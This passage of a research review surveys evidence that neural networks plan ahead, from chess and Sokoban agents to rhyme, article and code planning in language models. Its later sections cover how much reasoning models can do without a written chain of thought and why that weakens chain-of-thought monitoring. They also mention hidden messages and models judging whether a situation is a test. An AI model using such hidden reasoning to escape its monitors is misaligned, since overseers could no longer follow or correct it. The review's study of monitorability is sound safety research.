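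Lookahead worked much as usual in the forgotten puzzles. A probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and removing the layer-12 connection still lowered the probability of the right first move. But the last layers shifted towards safer play, often replacing a sacrifice with a quiet move. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

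The training method doesn't explain these failures. Leela's network learns to predict how often a tree search visits each move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. A network can therefore work out a good line and still play something else, so a short-sighted move isn't evidence of missing lookahead.

A newer Leela network makes similar mistakes. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that the network evaluates candidate moves along largely parallel pathways. In one position, it gave a probability of 28.8% to a queen move that delivered immediate checkmate and 35.8% to a pawn capture. A program that checked every move one step ahead would have ranked the checkmate first. Lin and colleagues traced the error to features that gave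 too much weight to defence.

When Miłosz and colleagues trained the same newer network further on puzzles alone, it made the largest tactical gains in their study, but its rating fell by roughly 260 points. This limits what the lookahead studies can explain about playing strength, because nearly all of their evidence comes from puzzles, and strength also depends on how well the network evaluates quieter positions.

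### Reading and changing plans in Sokoban

Leela and the transformer of Ruoss and colleagues both learned from the results of search. Research on Sokoban shows that a network can learn to look ahead without training on search results. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid but can't pull them, so one careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable.

*An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) introduced the agent that later researchers examined. The agent is a recurrent network, so it carries activations over from one move to the next. It runs through its three layers three times per move. Its training rewarded placing boxes on targets and finishing levels. It had no search procedure or built-in model of the game.

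Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes on the agent's activations at each square. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square. When drawn on the board as arrows, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In the paper's examples, the routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent replaced routes that turned out to be blocked.

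Bush and colleagues then built two types of level, each with a short and a long solution, and ran 200 variants of each type. One type tested the agent's own route and the other tested a box's route. The agent normally took the short solution. To alter the route, they added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route and its vector for a direction to the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level the long way.

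| Altered route | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random vectors, range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 27.8–33.7% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4.1–31.5% |

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on difficult standard levels. Their probe for box directions predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Changing the activations redirected a box as intended in 49.3% of cases. This rose to 82.5% when they counted redirecting the box in any of the three alternative directions as a success and excluded pushes that led to an obvious dead end.

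The agent also played better with more time to compute. Taufeeque and colleagues showed it the starting board for six extra steps without carrying out any moves, which raised its success rate by 4.7%. The gain was larger on harder levels. Beyond 16 extra steps, performance fell slightly. On levels the agent solved only with the extra time, it otherwise pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. The routes that Bush and colleagues read from the activations also became more accurate during such pauses.

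The agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step carried a penalty. Giving the network six extra steps of computation before its first move removed about 75% of the circles early in the game. The agent's planned routes also improved faster while it was circling than at comparable moments in other games. Training had apparently reinforced a habit that gave the network more time to compute before an irreversible push.

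Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). Certain groups of activations they call path channels store a direction of movement for each square. Learned connections extend a route by a square or so at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it. If two routes compete for the same box, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

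They erased what the network had stored from earlier steps in 37 randomly chosen path channels, which cut the success rate by 41.3%. Doing the same to the 37 non-path channels cut it by 10.5%. In another test, they removed the connections through which two equally good routes compete, and both routes stayed active. This suggests that the agent chooses between simultaneous plans, for which the 2024 study had found little evidence.

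### Pattern recognition and the reply from interventions

Strong play without search could be only pattern recognition, a possibility that Jenner and colleagues describe. A network might play a knight fork, which attacks two pieces at once, because the position resembles others where forks worked, without representing any later move. High ratings don't rule this out, since a network that had learned enough good patterns could also reach them.

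The interventions are harder to explain if Leela reacts only to the present arrangement, because the landing square of a move two turns later should then have no special influence. The rook's open path to h4 is part of the present pattern, which could explain why h4 matters. But Jenner and colleagues left the connection between the rook's present square and its landing square intact. They blocked only what the rook could affect after it arrived, and the network's preference for its chosen move still fell sharply. A pattern that includes what a piece will do from a square it hasn't reached is hard to distinguish from lookahead.

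The objection is weaker against the Sokoban evidence. Changing the agent's stored route without changing the board changed the route it followed over many moves. Extra computation on an unchanged board improved the route. A fixed association between boards and moves would not explain either result.

The transformer of Ruoss and colleagues shows how much foresight training can put into a network's immediate judgements, but it is unknown whether the network also uses online lookahead. Leela combines online lookahead with learned preferences that sometimes override it. The evidence for online lookahead is strongest for the Sokoban agent, because researchers can read its plan, change it and explain much of how the network builds it.

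### What remains when lookahead is limited

A restriction on online lookahead would leave amortised planning in place. Ruoss and colleagues trained small transformers of different depths with the same number of parameters. On a set of 1,000 puzzles, a 16-layer network solved 81.3% and a two-layer network solved 54.7%. Two layers allow only two rounds of attention, which leaves little room for working through a line move by move. The four-layer network solved only 40.5%, so the comparison between depths is rough. Even so, the two-layer network could often choose each move of a winning sequence in turn, although a search of its activations for future moves might find none.

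Limiting computation during play weakens a system that depends on it. Without extra steps at the start, the Sokoban agent fails some levels it could otherwise solve. The agent also gained time to compute by walking in circles, so a time limit can be less strict than it looks.

### What does not carry over to language

These results show that neural networks can learn to look ahead, but not that any particular language model does. Jenner and colleagues note that chess may favour lookahead unusually strongly. A chess puzzle also has one best line that an engine can check, while a sentence usually has many acceptable continuations, so researchers have no single correct continuation to look for in a language model.

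A plan's location is also easier to guess in a game than in text. Leela's activations at h4 are a natural place to look for a move to h4 because the square is already part of the input, whereas a word that a language model hasn't written yet has no position in the text. Even if a model encodes information about that word, it may not use it. *Where's the Plan?* reports that several models encode a coming rhyme at the line break, but only one of those tested relies on the information stored there.

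These networks were also trained differently from language models. Leela learned to match the results of a search, and the Sokoban agent learned from rewards that often came many moves after the decisive push. Next-token prediction provides neither signal, although some language models are also trained by reinforcement learning on completed tasks, which is closer to how the Sokoban agent learned.

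The Sokoban agent can also refine a plan over many moves because its activations pass directly from the end of one run to the start of the next. An ordinary language model can return results to its first layer only as tokens, though looped transformers repeat some of their layers before producing a token. A language model might therefore be unable to finish in one forward pass a plan that takes the Sokoban agent several moves to build.

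## Evidence that language models plan under greedy decoding

A plan small enough to fit into one forward pass can still be useful. For example, a model might choose the last word of a line or the noun after an article in advance. Researchers have looked for such plans in verse, ordinary sentences and short programs. Their experiments used no outside program to compare continuations, so any lookahead had to come from the network.

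### Reading a later word from the activations

The easiest way to look for a plan is to read later words from the model's current activations. Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Future Lens* with GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. The model completes "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". They copied the activation at "in" into a run on an unrelated prompt and checked whether the model would write "New York City" there too.

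With a prompt trained to bring out the information, the second run reproduced the model's next token in 97% of test cases. It reproduced the three tokens after that in 48%, 44% and 47% of cases, more than twice as often as a baseline that uses only pairs of adjacent tokens. The rates probably stay level because the second run also receives the tokens in between. For example, it already has "New" when it predicts "York". The accuracy of a linear readout, which uses only the copied activation, fell from 29% to 19% and then to 16%.

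As with the model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6, being able to predict a later token from a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses that information. Hanna and Ameisen found a similar gap between prediction and use in real models. They gave each model the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced an animal. A probe on the last token of the prompt could often predict which of four animals was coming. For Llama-3 8B, it scored between 0.6 and 0.7 on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. They then replaced the activations at that token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The story switched to the other animal less than 10% of the time, and in most cases the animal didn't change.

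The wording showed no preparation for the animal either. One model wrote about "a small, curious fox", but many other animals could be small and curious. The experiment doesn't rule out planning here, because a plan spread over several positions might survive when one is replaced, but it does show that a successful probe is poor evidence of planning.

To test whether a model's activations cause a later word (forward planning) and shape the words before it (backward planning), researchers have to change those activations and see what the model then writes.

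### The rhyming study of Claude 3.5 Haiku

The couplet about the carrot and the rabbit comes from an experiment that tested for both kinds of planning. Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to express Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations as features, each of which tends to stand for one concept. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. Features for the sound of "grab it" had helped activate them.

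When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The two versions differ after their first three words, because "like a starving" leads up to an animal and "a powerful" leads up to a habit. The planned word therefore affected a choice three words before the end of the line. When the researchers injected a feature for "green" at the same place, the model wrote a line that made sense and ended in "green" but, as Anthropic notes, no longer rhymed.

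In other poems the intervention changed the whole line. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. In the example where they tried the same change at other tokens, it worked only at the line break.

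For this model, the results contradict the premise that only the decoder compares continuations. The model wrote the original couplet under greedy decoding, yet two candidate endings were active inside the network, and removing one let the other shape the line.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or their tool may have had no feature for the planned word. Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the experiment on the same model because its weights are private, so later studies have used open models.

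### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen first studied plans that were one word long. They tested five models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on 458 descriptions of professions and objects. The noun required "an" in 105 cases, such as "accountant", and "a" in the rest.

All five models wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, but only the 14-billion-parameter model did as well on "an". The two smallest models always wrote "a", and the larger of the two middle models did better on "an" than the smaller.

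An inability to work out the answer doesn't fully explain the failures. In a companion task, the models completed sentences like "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The smallest models subtracted correctly but wrote "there are 1 dog". They could work out the number when they reached it, but they didn't use it one word earlier to choose the verb. Models with 8 billion parameters or more chose "is" correctly every time.

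To find out how the larger models chose the article, Hanna and Ameisen looked for features that were active just before it and that promoted the coming noun. They changed these features in two ways:

- On examples the model got right, they set the features to zero. The probability of the correct article fell when that article was "an".
- On examples the model got wrong, they multiplied the features by five. The probability of "an" rose sharply where it was correct, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models.

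Neither change had much effect on nouns that take "a". This makes sense if the model writes "a" by default and uses the noun only to switch to "an". Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help.

One alternative explanation is that the "accountant" feature pushes directly towards the token "an", with no intermediate step. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by amplifying the noun features while holding all other features fixed. Most of the effect disappeared, so the influence runs largely through other features, including some that promote the article. The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, but this is less plausible for "is 1 dog", where the same kind of planning appeared.

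A Spanish version, in which the models had to choose between "el" and "la", gave much weaker results, so planning for one kind of agreement evidently doesn't guarantee planning for the other. No model wrote "la" in more than 60% of the cases that called for it, and changing the few noun features that Hanna and Ameisen could find had little effect.

### Rhymes in open models

The same Qwen3 models showed little planning across a whole line of verse. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 first lines and had them write each second line with greedy decoding. The largest of the five models rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme.

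The larger models mostly rhymed using a mechanism that starts near the end of the second line. They show little sign of a plan when they begin that line. Features that mark the approaching line end then make the model attend back to the end of the first line, where features for the rhyme sound are active. The model copies the sound forward and picks a word that matches. When Hanna and Ameisen activated the line-end features too early, most models produced the rhyme more than two words ahead of time.

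The researchers then tested for planning by suppressing the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and amplifying a different one. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The words between that point and the new rhyme also changed, by more than random sampling would change them.

Hanna and Ameisen then tested whether the new words prepared for the new rhyme. They removed the last word from both the original and the altered second lines and had the model supply it, while still steering towards the new rhyme. If the altered line prepared for that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often after the altered line than after the original. It produced the new rhyme about equally often after both, so the intervention had changed the wording without making it fit the new ending better.

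The models did show signs of planning over short phrases. Some features promoted a particular upcoming word, such as "night". Amplifying these features in ordinary prose could change "She saw a cat and started to follow it" to "She saw a cat in the night". But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the altered texts contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the preceding phrase to fit it.

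*Where's the Plan?* covers 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models and in every Gemma-3 model, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme better than a probe one token later. Activation patching at the line break redirected 67% of completions to a different rhyme in Gemma-3-27B and at most 7% in any other model.

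Patching the last word of the first line redirected between 37% and 90% of completions in all but the two smallest Qwen3 models. This is weak evidence of a plan, because a model without one would also use the word it had to rhyme with. In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme information moves from that word to the line break at around layer 30, mainly through five attention heads. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the percentages are rough. It also measured only the final rhyme, not whether the words before it changed to fit.

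Maar and colleagues did test the words before the rhyme, in 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They wrote a steering vector for each pair of rhyme sounds:

steering vector = 1.5 × (average activation for lines with the new rhyme − average activation for lines with the old rhyme)

They added this vector to the activations at a single token and let the model write the second line. When added at the last word of the first line, the vector produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed, except in the models that rhymed worst. When added at the line break, it had a marked effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. The line-break result for Gemma-3-27B agrees with *Where's the Plan?*.

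To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. In one couplet, the first line ended in "brick", and the model had followed it with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". Without the first line, the model had no reason to rhyme with "brick", so if it still tended to choose words ending in "-ick", the rest of the second line must have been leading towards them. Every model completed its lines with the original rhyme sound more often than chance. Lines written under steering led towards the new sound about as strongly as normal lines led towards theirs.

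Maar and colleagues ran a similar test on questions with answers such as "an eye" or "a heart". Steering at the question mark changed both the noun and the article before it in all 23 models. They conclude that all language models with at least 1 billion parameters plan without writing the plan out.

### Plans in computer code

Programs are a useful test because a small early choice can commit the writer to a particular solution. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* examines Google's Gemma-2-2B on short Python tasks. A feature counts as a plan if it promotes a later token and if subtracting it changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and makes the later token disappear.

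In one task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. Python counts from zero, so the correct program contains "x[1]". A feature promoting "1" was already active eight tokens earlier, when the model was about to write a comma. With that feature suppressed, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its tests. The comma was useful only because the sorting instruction would follow it.

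In another task, the model had to compute tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid. It normally wrote the formula n(n+1)(n+2)/6. A feature promoting the "2" in (n+2) was active before the model wrote the first bracket. Suppressing this feature made the model begin an incorrect recursive solution.

The researchers took 60 tasks that the model could solve and found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. They left the other 36 unclassified. In some cases the later token already appeared in the prompt, so the feature might only have reflected the prompt. In others, suppressing the feature turned the output into nonsense, which could mean that they had removed a plan or that they had damaged the model. The method also assumes that a feature that promotes a token is about that token. Some features promoted one relevant token alongside several unrelated ones.

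These results are for the version of the model trained to follow instructions. The base version solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It often had the wrong plan or too many plans. On the tetrahedral task, it had one feature for the correct "2" and another for a minus sign from a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign feature led it to write the correct formula. A model can therefore plan and still fail, as Leela does when it finds a winning line but plays a different move.

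### How much a prompt's activations reveal about later steps

The experiments so far looked for a particular word or sound. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured the horizon without choosing a target in advance. They trained small transformers on artificial tasks and compressed all of a model's activations on the prompt into one code from a limited set. They did the same for the final activation behind each token the model went on to write. They then measured the mutual information between the prompt's code A and a later token's code B:

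I(A; B) = sum over all pairs (a, b) of p(a, b) × log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The result is zero if knowing one code doesn't help to predict the other, and it grows as the codes become more closely linked.

The activations must be compressed because the prompt determines every later token under greedy decoding, so the full activations would contain complete information about those tokens even if the model never planned. A short code can keep only the most prominent differences between prompts. High mutual information between the code and a later step therefore suggests that the step is prominent in how the model has processed the prompt.

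On text generated from an artificial grammar, the information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In another task, the prompt listed a graph's connections in random order, and the model had to write a route from a fixed start to a fixed goal. On short routes, however, the prompt's code held more information about the second intermediate stop than about the first. On longer routes, with four intermediate stops, the information stayed fairly high throughout.

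Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model works backwards from the goal, as a person might. They also note that the stop nearest the goal may simply be easier to identify from the list of connections.

Each graph had two correct routes and one decoy. When the model solved a short problem, its encoding of the prompt held 7.6 times as much information about the correct route the model didn't take as about the decoy. On long problems, the ratio was only 1.45. This suggests that the model represents alternatives before it chooses one, as Haiku did with "rabbit" and "habit".

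This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Haiku because nobody changed the codes to see whether the route changed. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use mutual information only to compare positions and routes within an experiment, not as a direct measure of planning.

### Why the studies disagree

The table compares the experiments that intervened on a model's activations.

| Study | Models | Task | Did changing the activations change the later word? | Did the words before it come to fit? |
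|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Couplets | Yes, in 70% of 25 poems | Yes, in the published examples |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | "a" or "an" | Often, when they amplified the noun | Yes; reliable without help only at 14B |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Couplets | About 40% of the time in the larger models | Little sign of it |
| *Where's the Plan?* | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Couplets | At the line break, only in Gemma-3-27B | Not tested |
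| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Couplets and questions | Yes, in most models about as often as they normally rhymed | Yes, in all models |
| *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* | Gemma-2-2B | Couplet | No early plan found | No |
| *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* | Gemma-2-2B | Code | Yes, in 13 of 60 tasks | Yes, in the same 13 |

Some of the differences are between the models themselves. Given the same line about the carrot, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Features promoting "habit" affected its output only just before it wrote that word. The model combined cues about sound and compulsion at that point and still produced a good rhyme.

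Whether a given model plans also depends on the task. Qwen3-14B plans for "an accountant" but seldom for a whole line, and Gemma-2-2B plans some programs and improvises others. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry rhyme information in Gemma-2-9B contribute little when the model answers questions. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan case by case, starting where planning most improves their predictions. If so, a model's failure to plan on one task is weak evidence about whether it plans on another.

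Maar and colleagues' test could detect weaker preparation for a rhyme than Hanna and Ameisen's could. When Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the earlier words in a line led up to its new rhyme, the first line was still in the model's context and they were still steering the model. Either influence could have hidden a small contribution from those words. Maar and colleagues removed both influences. Their test couldn't show how early the preparation began, though, because a line's last two or three words could be enough for it to pass.

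Maar and colleagues' article test has the opposite weakness, because its steering vector contains every average difference between questions about eyes and questions about hearts, which may include a direct preference for "an" or "a". A change of article therefore doesn't prove that the noun caused it. Hanna and Ameisen's test addresses this more directly because it holds the other features fixed. They also asked whether a model reliably chose the right article, while Maar and colleagues looked for a shift in how often it chose each one. A small model could show that shift without reliably choosing the right article.

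The choice of where to intervene can reverse a finding about planning. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) first reported that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B had the same planning site as Haiku, the line break. A July 2026 correction stated that the effective site was the last token of the prompt, and that intervening at the line break had no effect in these models.

In the main example, the prompt ended with "And found a hidden passage", so the model had only the rhyming word left to write. Injecting a feature for "around" at the last token raised that word's probability from almost nothing to 0.457. This is good evidence that the feature controls the next word, but the injection came too late to show that the model planned the line.

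Jacopin also tried steering vectors on Gemma-2-2B, but they produced the intended rhyme less than 0.5% of the time. Maar and colleagues succeeded with similar vectors on models of comparable size. The two studies used different prompts, and Jacopin's model didn't rhyme unless the prompt began with an example couplet. An intervention may therefore fail more because of the experimental setup than because of the model.

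Finally, the studies define planning differently. Maar and colleagues count a rhyme sound as a plan, even if the model keeps reading it from the first line. The code study requires a specific later token. *Where's the Plan?* tests whether the model has moved the rhyme information to the line break and uses it there. A model that attends back to "brick" as it generates text, and fits only its last few words to the rhyme, would count as planning only under the first definition. Much of the dispute over whether planning is universal or rare comes from cases like this.

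### How far ahead the models plan

In the open models, these experiments mostly give evidence of planning only a few words ahead, such as one word for "an accountant" and two for "in the night". The longest horizon in Maar and colleagues' verse examples is four words, in Gemma-2-9B. The model normally followed "Soaring above" with "where true joy will sing". Steering it towards "-ight" changed this to "bathed in a golden light", so the new rhyme had already affected the word four places before it. In the same model, the heads that carry the rhyme usually have a substantial effect only near the end of the line. The sorting program shows a horizon of eight tokens, but Python's syntax fixes most of them once the model has written the comma.

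These distances are lower bounds, because each experiment could detect only the kind of plan it was designed to detect and would have missed a longer plan stored in another form. Amortised planning would also go undetected, since it would leave no representation of a later word to find.

Planning generally increases with model size. Larger Qwen3 models choose "an" more reliably and adapt a phrase to a planned word better, and larger models tend to score higher on Maar and colleagues' planning measures. Size isn't the only influence, though. Llama-3.1-70B didn't use rhyme information at the line break, while the much smaller Gemma-2-9B did. Instruction-tuned models also scored higher than base models of the same size.

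Researchers have done little causal testing of this kind on frontier models. The only commercial model in these experiments, Claude 3.5 Haiku, is a small model from 2024. It showed the strongest planning across a line of verse. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its method captured only a fraction of the model's computation and took a few hours of human work even for prompts of a few dozen words. Hanna and Ameisen couldn't study harder tasks because the Qwen3 models they used weren't good enough at them.

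The tests also cover only plans that the model doesn't write down, and a model can make much longer plans in a chain of thought. So a developer can't rely on the short planning horizons measured in small open models to argue that a current model can look only a few words ahead.

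## What cutting or removing written reasoning limits

A cap on the chain of thought differs from a narrow beam because it can take away computation that the answer depends on. For example, in Parity, a standard test for transformers, the model gets a sequence of digits and has to say whether a particular digit appears an even or odd number of times. With a chain of thought, it can write a running count as it goes through the sequence. Each count becomes part of its input, so the next forward pass only has to update that count for one more digit. Without a chain of thought, the model has to get from the sequence to the answer in one forward pass. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that models did little better than guessing on Parity when they had to answer directly.

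Narrowing a beam search reduces the number of candidate texts, but the model still runs a forward pass for every token of the text it keeps. Cutting a reasoning budget from 1,000 tokens to 10 removes 990 forward passes, along with any intermediate results the model would have written. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) compares the chain of thought to working memory and argues that a transformer has to use it for any sufficiently long series of dependent steps. The number of dependent steps the network can compute without it depends on the network's depth.

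A cap on written reasoning doesn't change the computation in the remaining forward passes. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote its couplet about the rabbit without any reasoning text before it, so a reasoning budget of zero would not have affected its plan for the couplet. To know what a cap achieves, a developer has to know how much the model can do before it writes anything.

### How much models can do without a chain of thought

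Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues made the broadest measurement in their June 2026 paper *Think Fast*, which they summarise in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, tool use and safety-related skills such as hiding messages in ordinary text. They used prompts and restrictions on the output format to stop the models from writing any reasoning before they answered.

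To compare such different questions, the researchers estimated how long each would take a person with a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model. They used measured times for some benchmarks, ran small trials for others, and for the rest gave Claude Opus 4.7 examples of human times and used its estimates. As a second measure of difficulty, they had OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini try each question eight times and took the smallest number of reasoning tokens it used in a successful attempt. They dropped questions that o3-mini never solved.

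For each model, they then fitted a logistic curve to its success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

p(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to answer a question, b sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as questions get longer, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which the model succeeds on half the questions. If b were 1, a model with a three-minute horizon would solve 75% of one-minute questions and 9% of half-hour questions. Using o3-mini's token counts instead of human time in the same procedure gives a token horizon.

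| Measure of difficulty | GPT-5.5 at 50% success | Doubling time | 95% interval | Projection for 2028 | Projection for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | about 3 minutes | 373 days | 167–691 days | about 7 minutes | about 25 minutes |
| o3-mini reasoning tokens | about 1,500 | 437 days | 341–571 days | about 3,700 | about 12,000 |

The interval for human time is wide, ranging from growth of 1.4 times a year to 4.5 times a year. The interval for tokens is narrower partly because Ward and colleagues modelled the uncertainty in the human times but not in the token counts. The trend held up fairly well when they dropped any single model or used only questions with measured human times. Within subject areas, doubling times ranged from 246 to 387 days.

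Some of the success may come from recall, because the benchmarks include factual questions. But the scores could also be too low, because reasoning models seldom have to answer immediately and better prompting might help them. Ward and colleagues therefore treat the result as a lower bound on how much reasoning a model could do without revealing it.

The same figures show how much capability models would now lose if they couldn't reason in writing. Kwa and colleagues had earlier found that time horizons on software tasks doubled every 182 days when models could write out their reasoning, about twice as fast as without it. The two trends separated after GPT-4. Ward and colleagues conclude that most of the gains since then have come from reasoning in text, which a token budget can remove.

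They think three minutes' worth of reasoning could be enough for a single decision, such as whether to comply with an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test. They doubt it is enough for a complex long-term plan to gain power. That seems right for a plan the model would have to work out from scratch in one go. But an agent makes many decisions in a row, and a series of quick ones can have a long-range effect if training has shaped each of them. For example, the two-layer chess transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained could often complete a winning sequence with very little computation per move.

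### Why a time horizon is not a planning horizon

Three minutes of human time is a measure of a task's difficulty, not of how many steps ahead the model looked or whether it looked ahead at all. A person might take three minutes to add up a long column of figures, which requires no looking ahead, but only a few seconds to finish a couplet, even though choosing the rhyme first means looking six or seven words ahead.

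The time a person needs also depends on their method, and the network may use a different one. A person working line by line may need minutes for a problem that a network can partly recall and partly compute in parallel. The token horizon has the same limitation. GPT-5.5 solves half of the questions for which o3-mini needs about 1,500 reasoning tokens, but it may not carry out 1,500 tokens' worth of steps in its activations.

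Developers can't convert a no-CoT time horizon into a number of moves or words, but they can use it to estimate which tasks a model could still do without writing out its reasoning. If a dangerous task is well within that range, a token budget offers little protection against it.

### Better prediction reduces the need to write

No-CoT performance also depends on how well the network predicts text. The usual measure is perplexity, which is based on the surprisal of each token that actually came next:

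perplexity = exp(average surprisal per token)

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that models do better without a chain of thought when their base model, the network after its initial training on next-token prediction, has a lower perplexity. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. Some architecture changes also improved performance without a chain of thought.

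A plausible reason for the link is that written text often gives results without the working that led to them. If a page in the training data has "17 × 24 =" followed by "408", a network that can do the multiplication within one pass will give "408" a higher probability than one that can't. Across billions of such cases, training that improves prediction also rewards calculation without written steps. The same pressure can lead a network to predict the last word of a poet's line in advance.

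Pachocki and colleagues also measured CoT controllability, or how far a model can control what it writes in its chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models can increase it. They treat both quantities as imperfect proxies for how well a monitor can follow a model's reasoning, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor this way.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a LessWrong post of 5 December 2026, extends the comparison to other models. Draganover reports a strong correlation between the perplexity of base models and the performance, without chain of thought, of the finished models built from them. Draganover also asks all leading developers to publish this relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done.

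Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, gives the post's main estimate that an internal OpenAI model can do tasks that take a person 25 minutes, with error bars from 15 to 50 minutes. Ward and colleagues' median projection didn't reach 25 minutes until 2030. The difference may be partly due to method, because the two estimates may be based on different questions, but even 15 minutes would be well ahead of Ward and colleagues' trend.

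Perplexity doesn't fully explain no-CoT performance. According to Barlark, GPT-6 Astra scored about 6.6 standard deviations above the trend for earlier models on one benchmark, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 8 above it on another. OpenAI's trend line includes Astra, which makes the model look ordinary, so Barlark refitted the line without it. Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, though Raschka notes in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* that OpenAI has not confirmed this. If architecture is the cause, no-CoT performance could rise even if perplexity stayed constant.

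Outside researchers have trouble checking such figures because they can't always switch off a commercial model's reasoning. The post left out any Claude model that reasoned in more than 10% of samples. For the other Claude models, it marked any sample with reasoning as wrong, which would tend to understate what those models can do.

### Cutting the reasoning partway

Removing the whole chain of thought shows what a model can do without it, but not which parts of the chain a particular answer needed. To test that, researchers use truncation. They first let the model write its full reasoning and record its answer. Then they cut the reasoning off after the first sentence, after the second, and so on, and make the model answer from what is left each time. If the answer stays the same after a cut, it did not depend on the missing text.

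Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic used this test on multiple-choice questions in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). Cuts often changed the answers to algebra word problems but seldom changed those to easy science questions. On most tasks, larger and more capable models relied less on their written reasoning. The study predates models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length.

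Bentham, Stringham and Marasović repeated part of the work on three other families of models in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024). They compared the models' answers after full reasoning with their answers after none, the most extreme cut. Under some conditions, they found a similar pattern across model sizes. But small models tend to favour particular answer letters, so their two answers can match for reasons unrelated to the question. After the researchers corrected for this bias, the measure of reliance on reasoning largely tracked accuracy, so it is doubtful that it measures anything else.

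In newer work, Xu and colleagues let a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, write five tokens of reasoning, then used a trained probe to estimate how certain its answer already was. If the probe indicated that one answer was clearly the most likely, they stopped the reasoning and had the model answer directly.

| Task | Share of questions with reasoning skipped, strict threshold | Share skipped, looser threshold |
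|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0% | 0% |
| Common-sense questions (CSQA) | 16.2% | 28.8% |
| General knowledge exam (MMLU) | 12.4% | 20.2% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| Average over 12 tasks | 2.8% | 6.2% |

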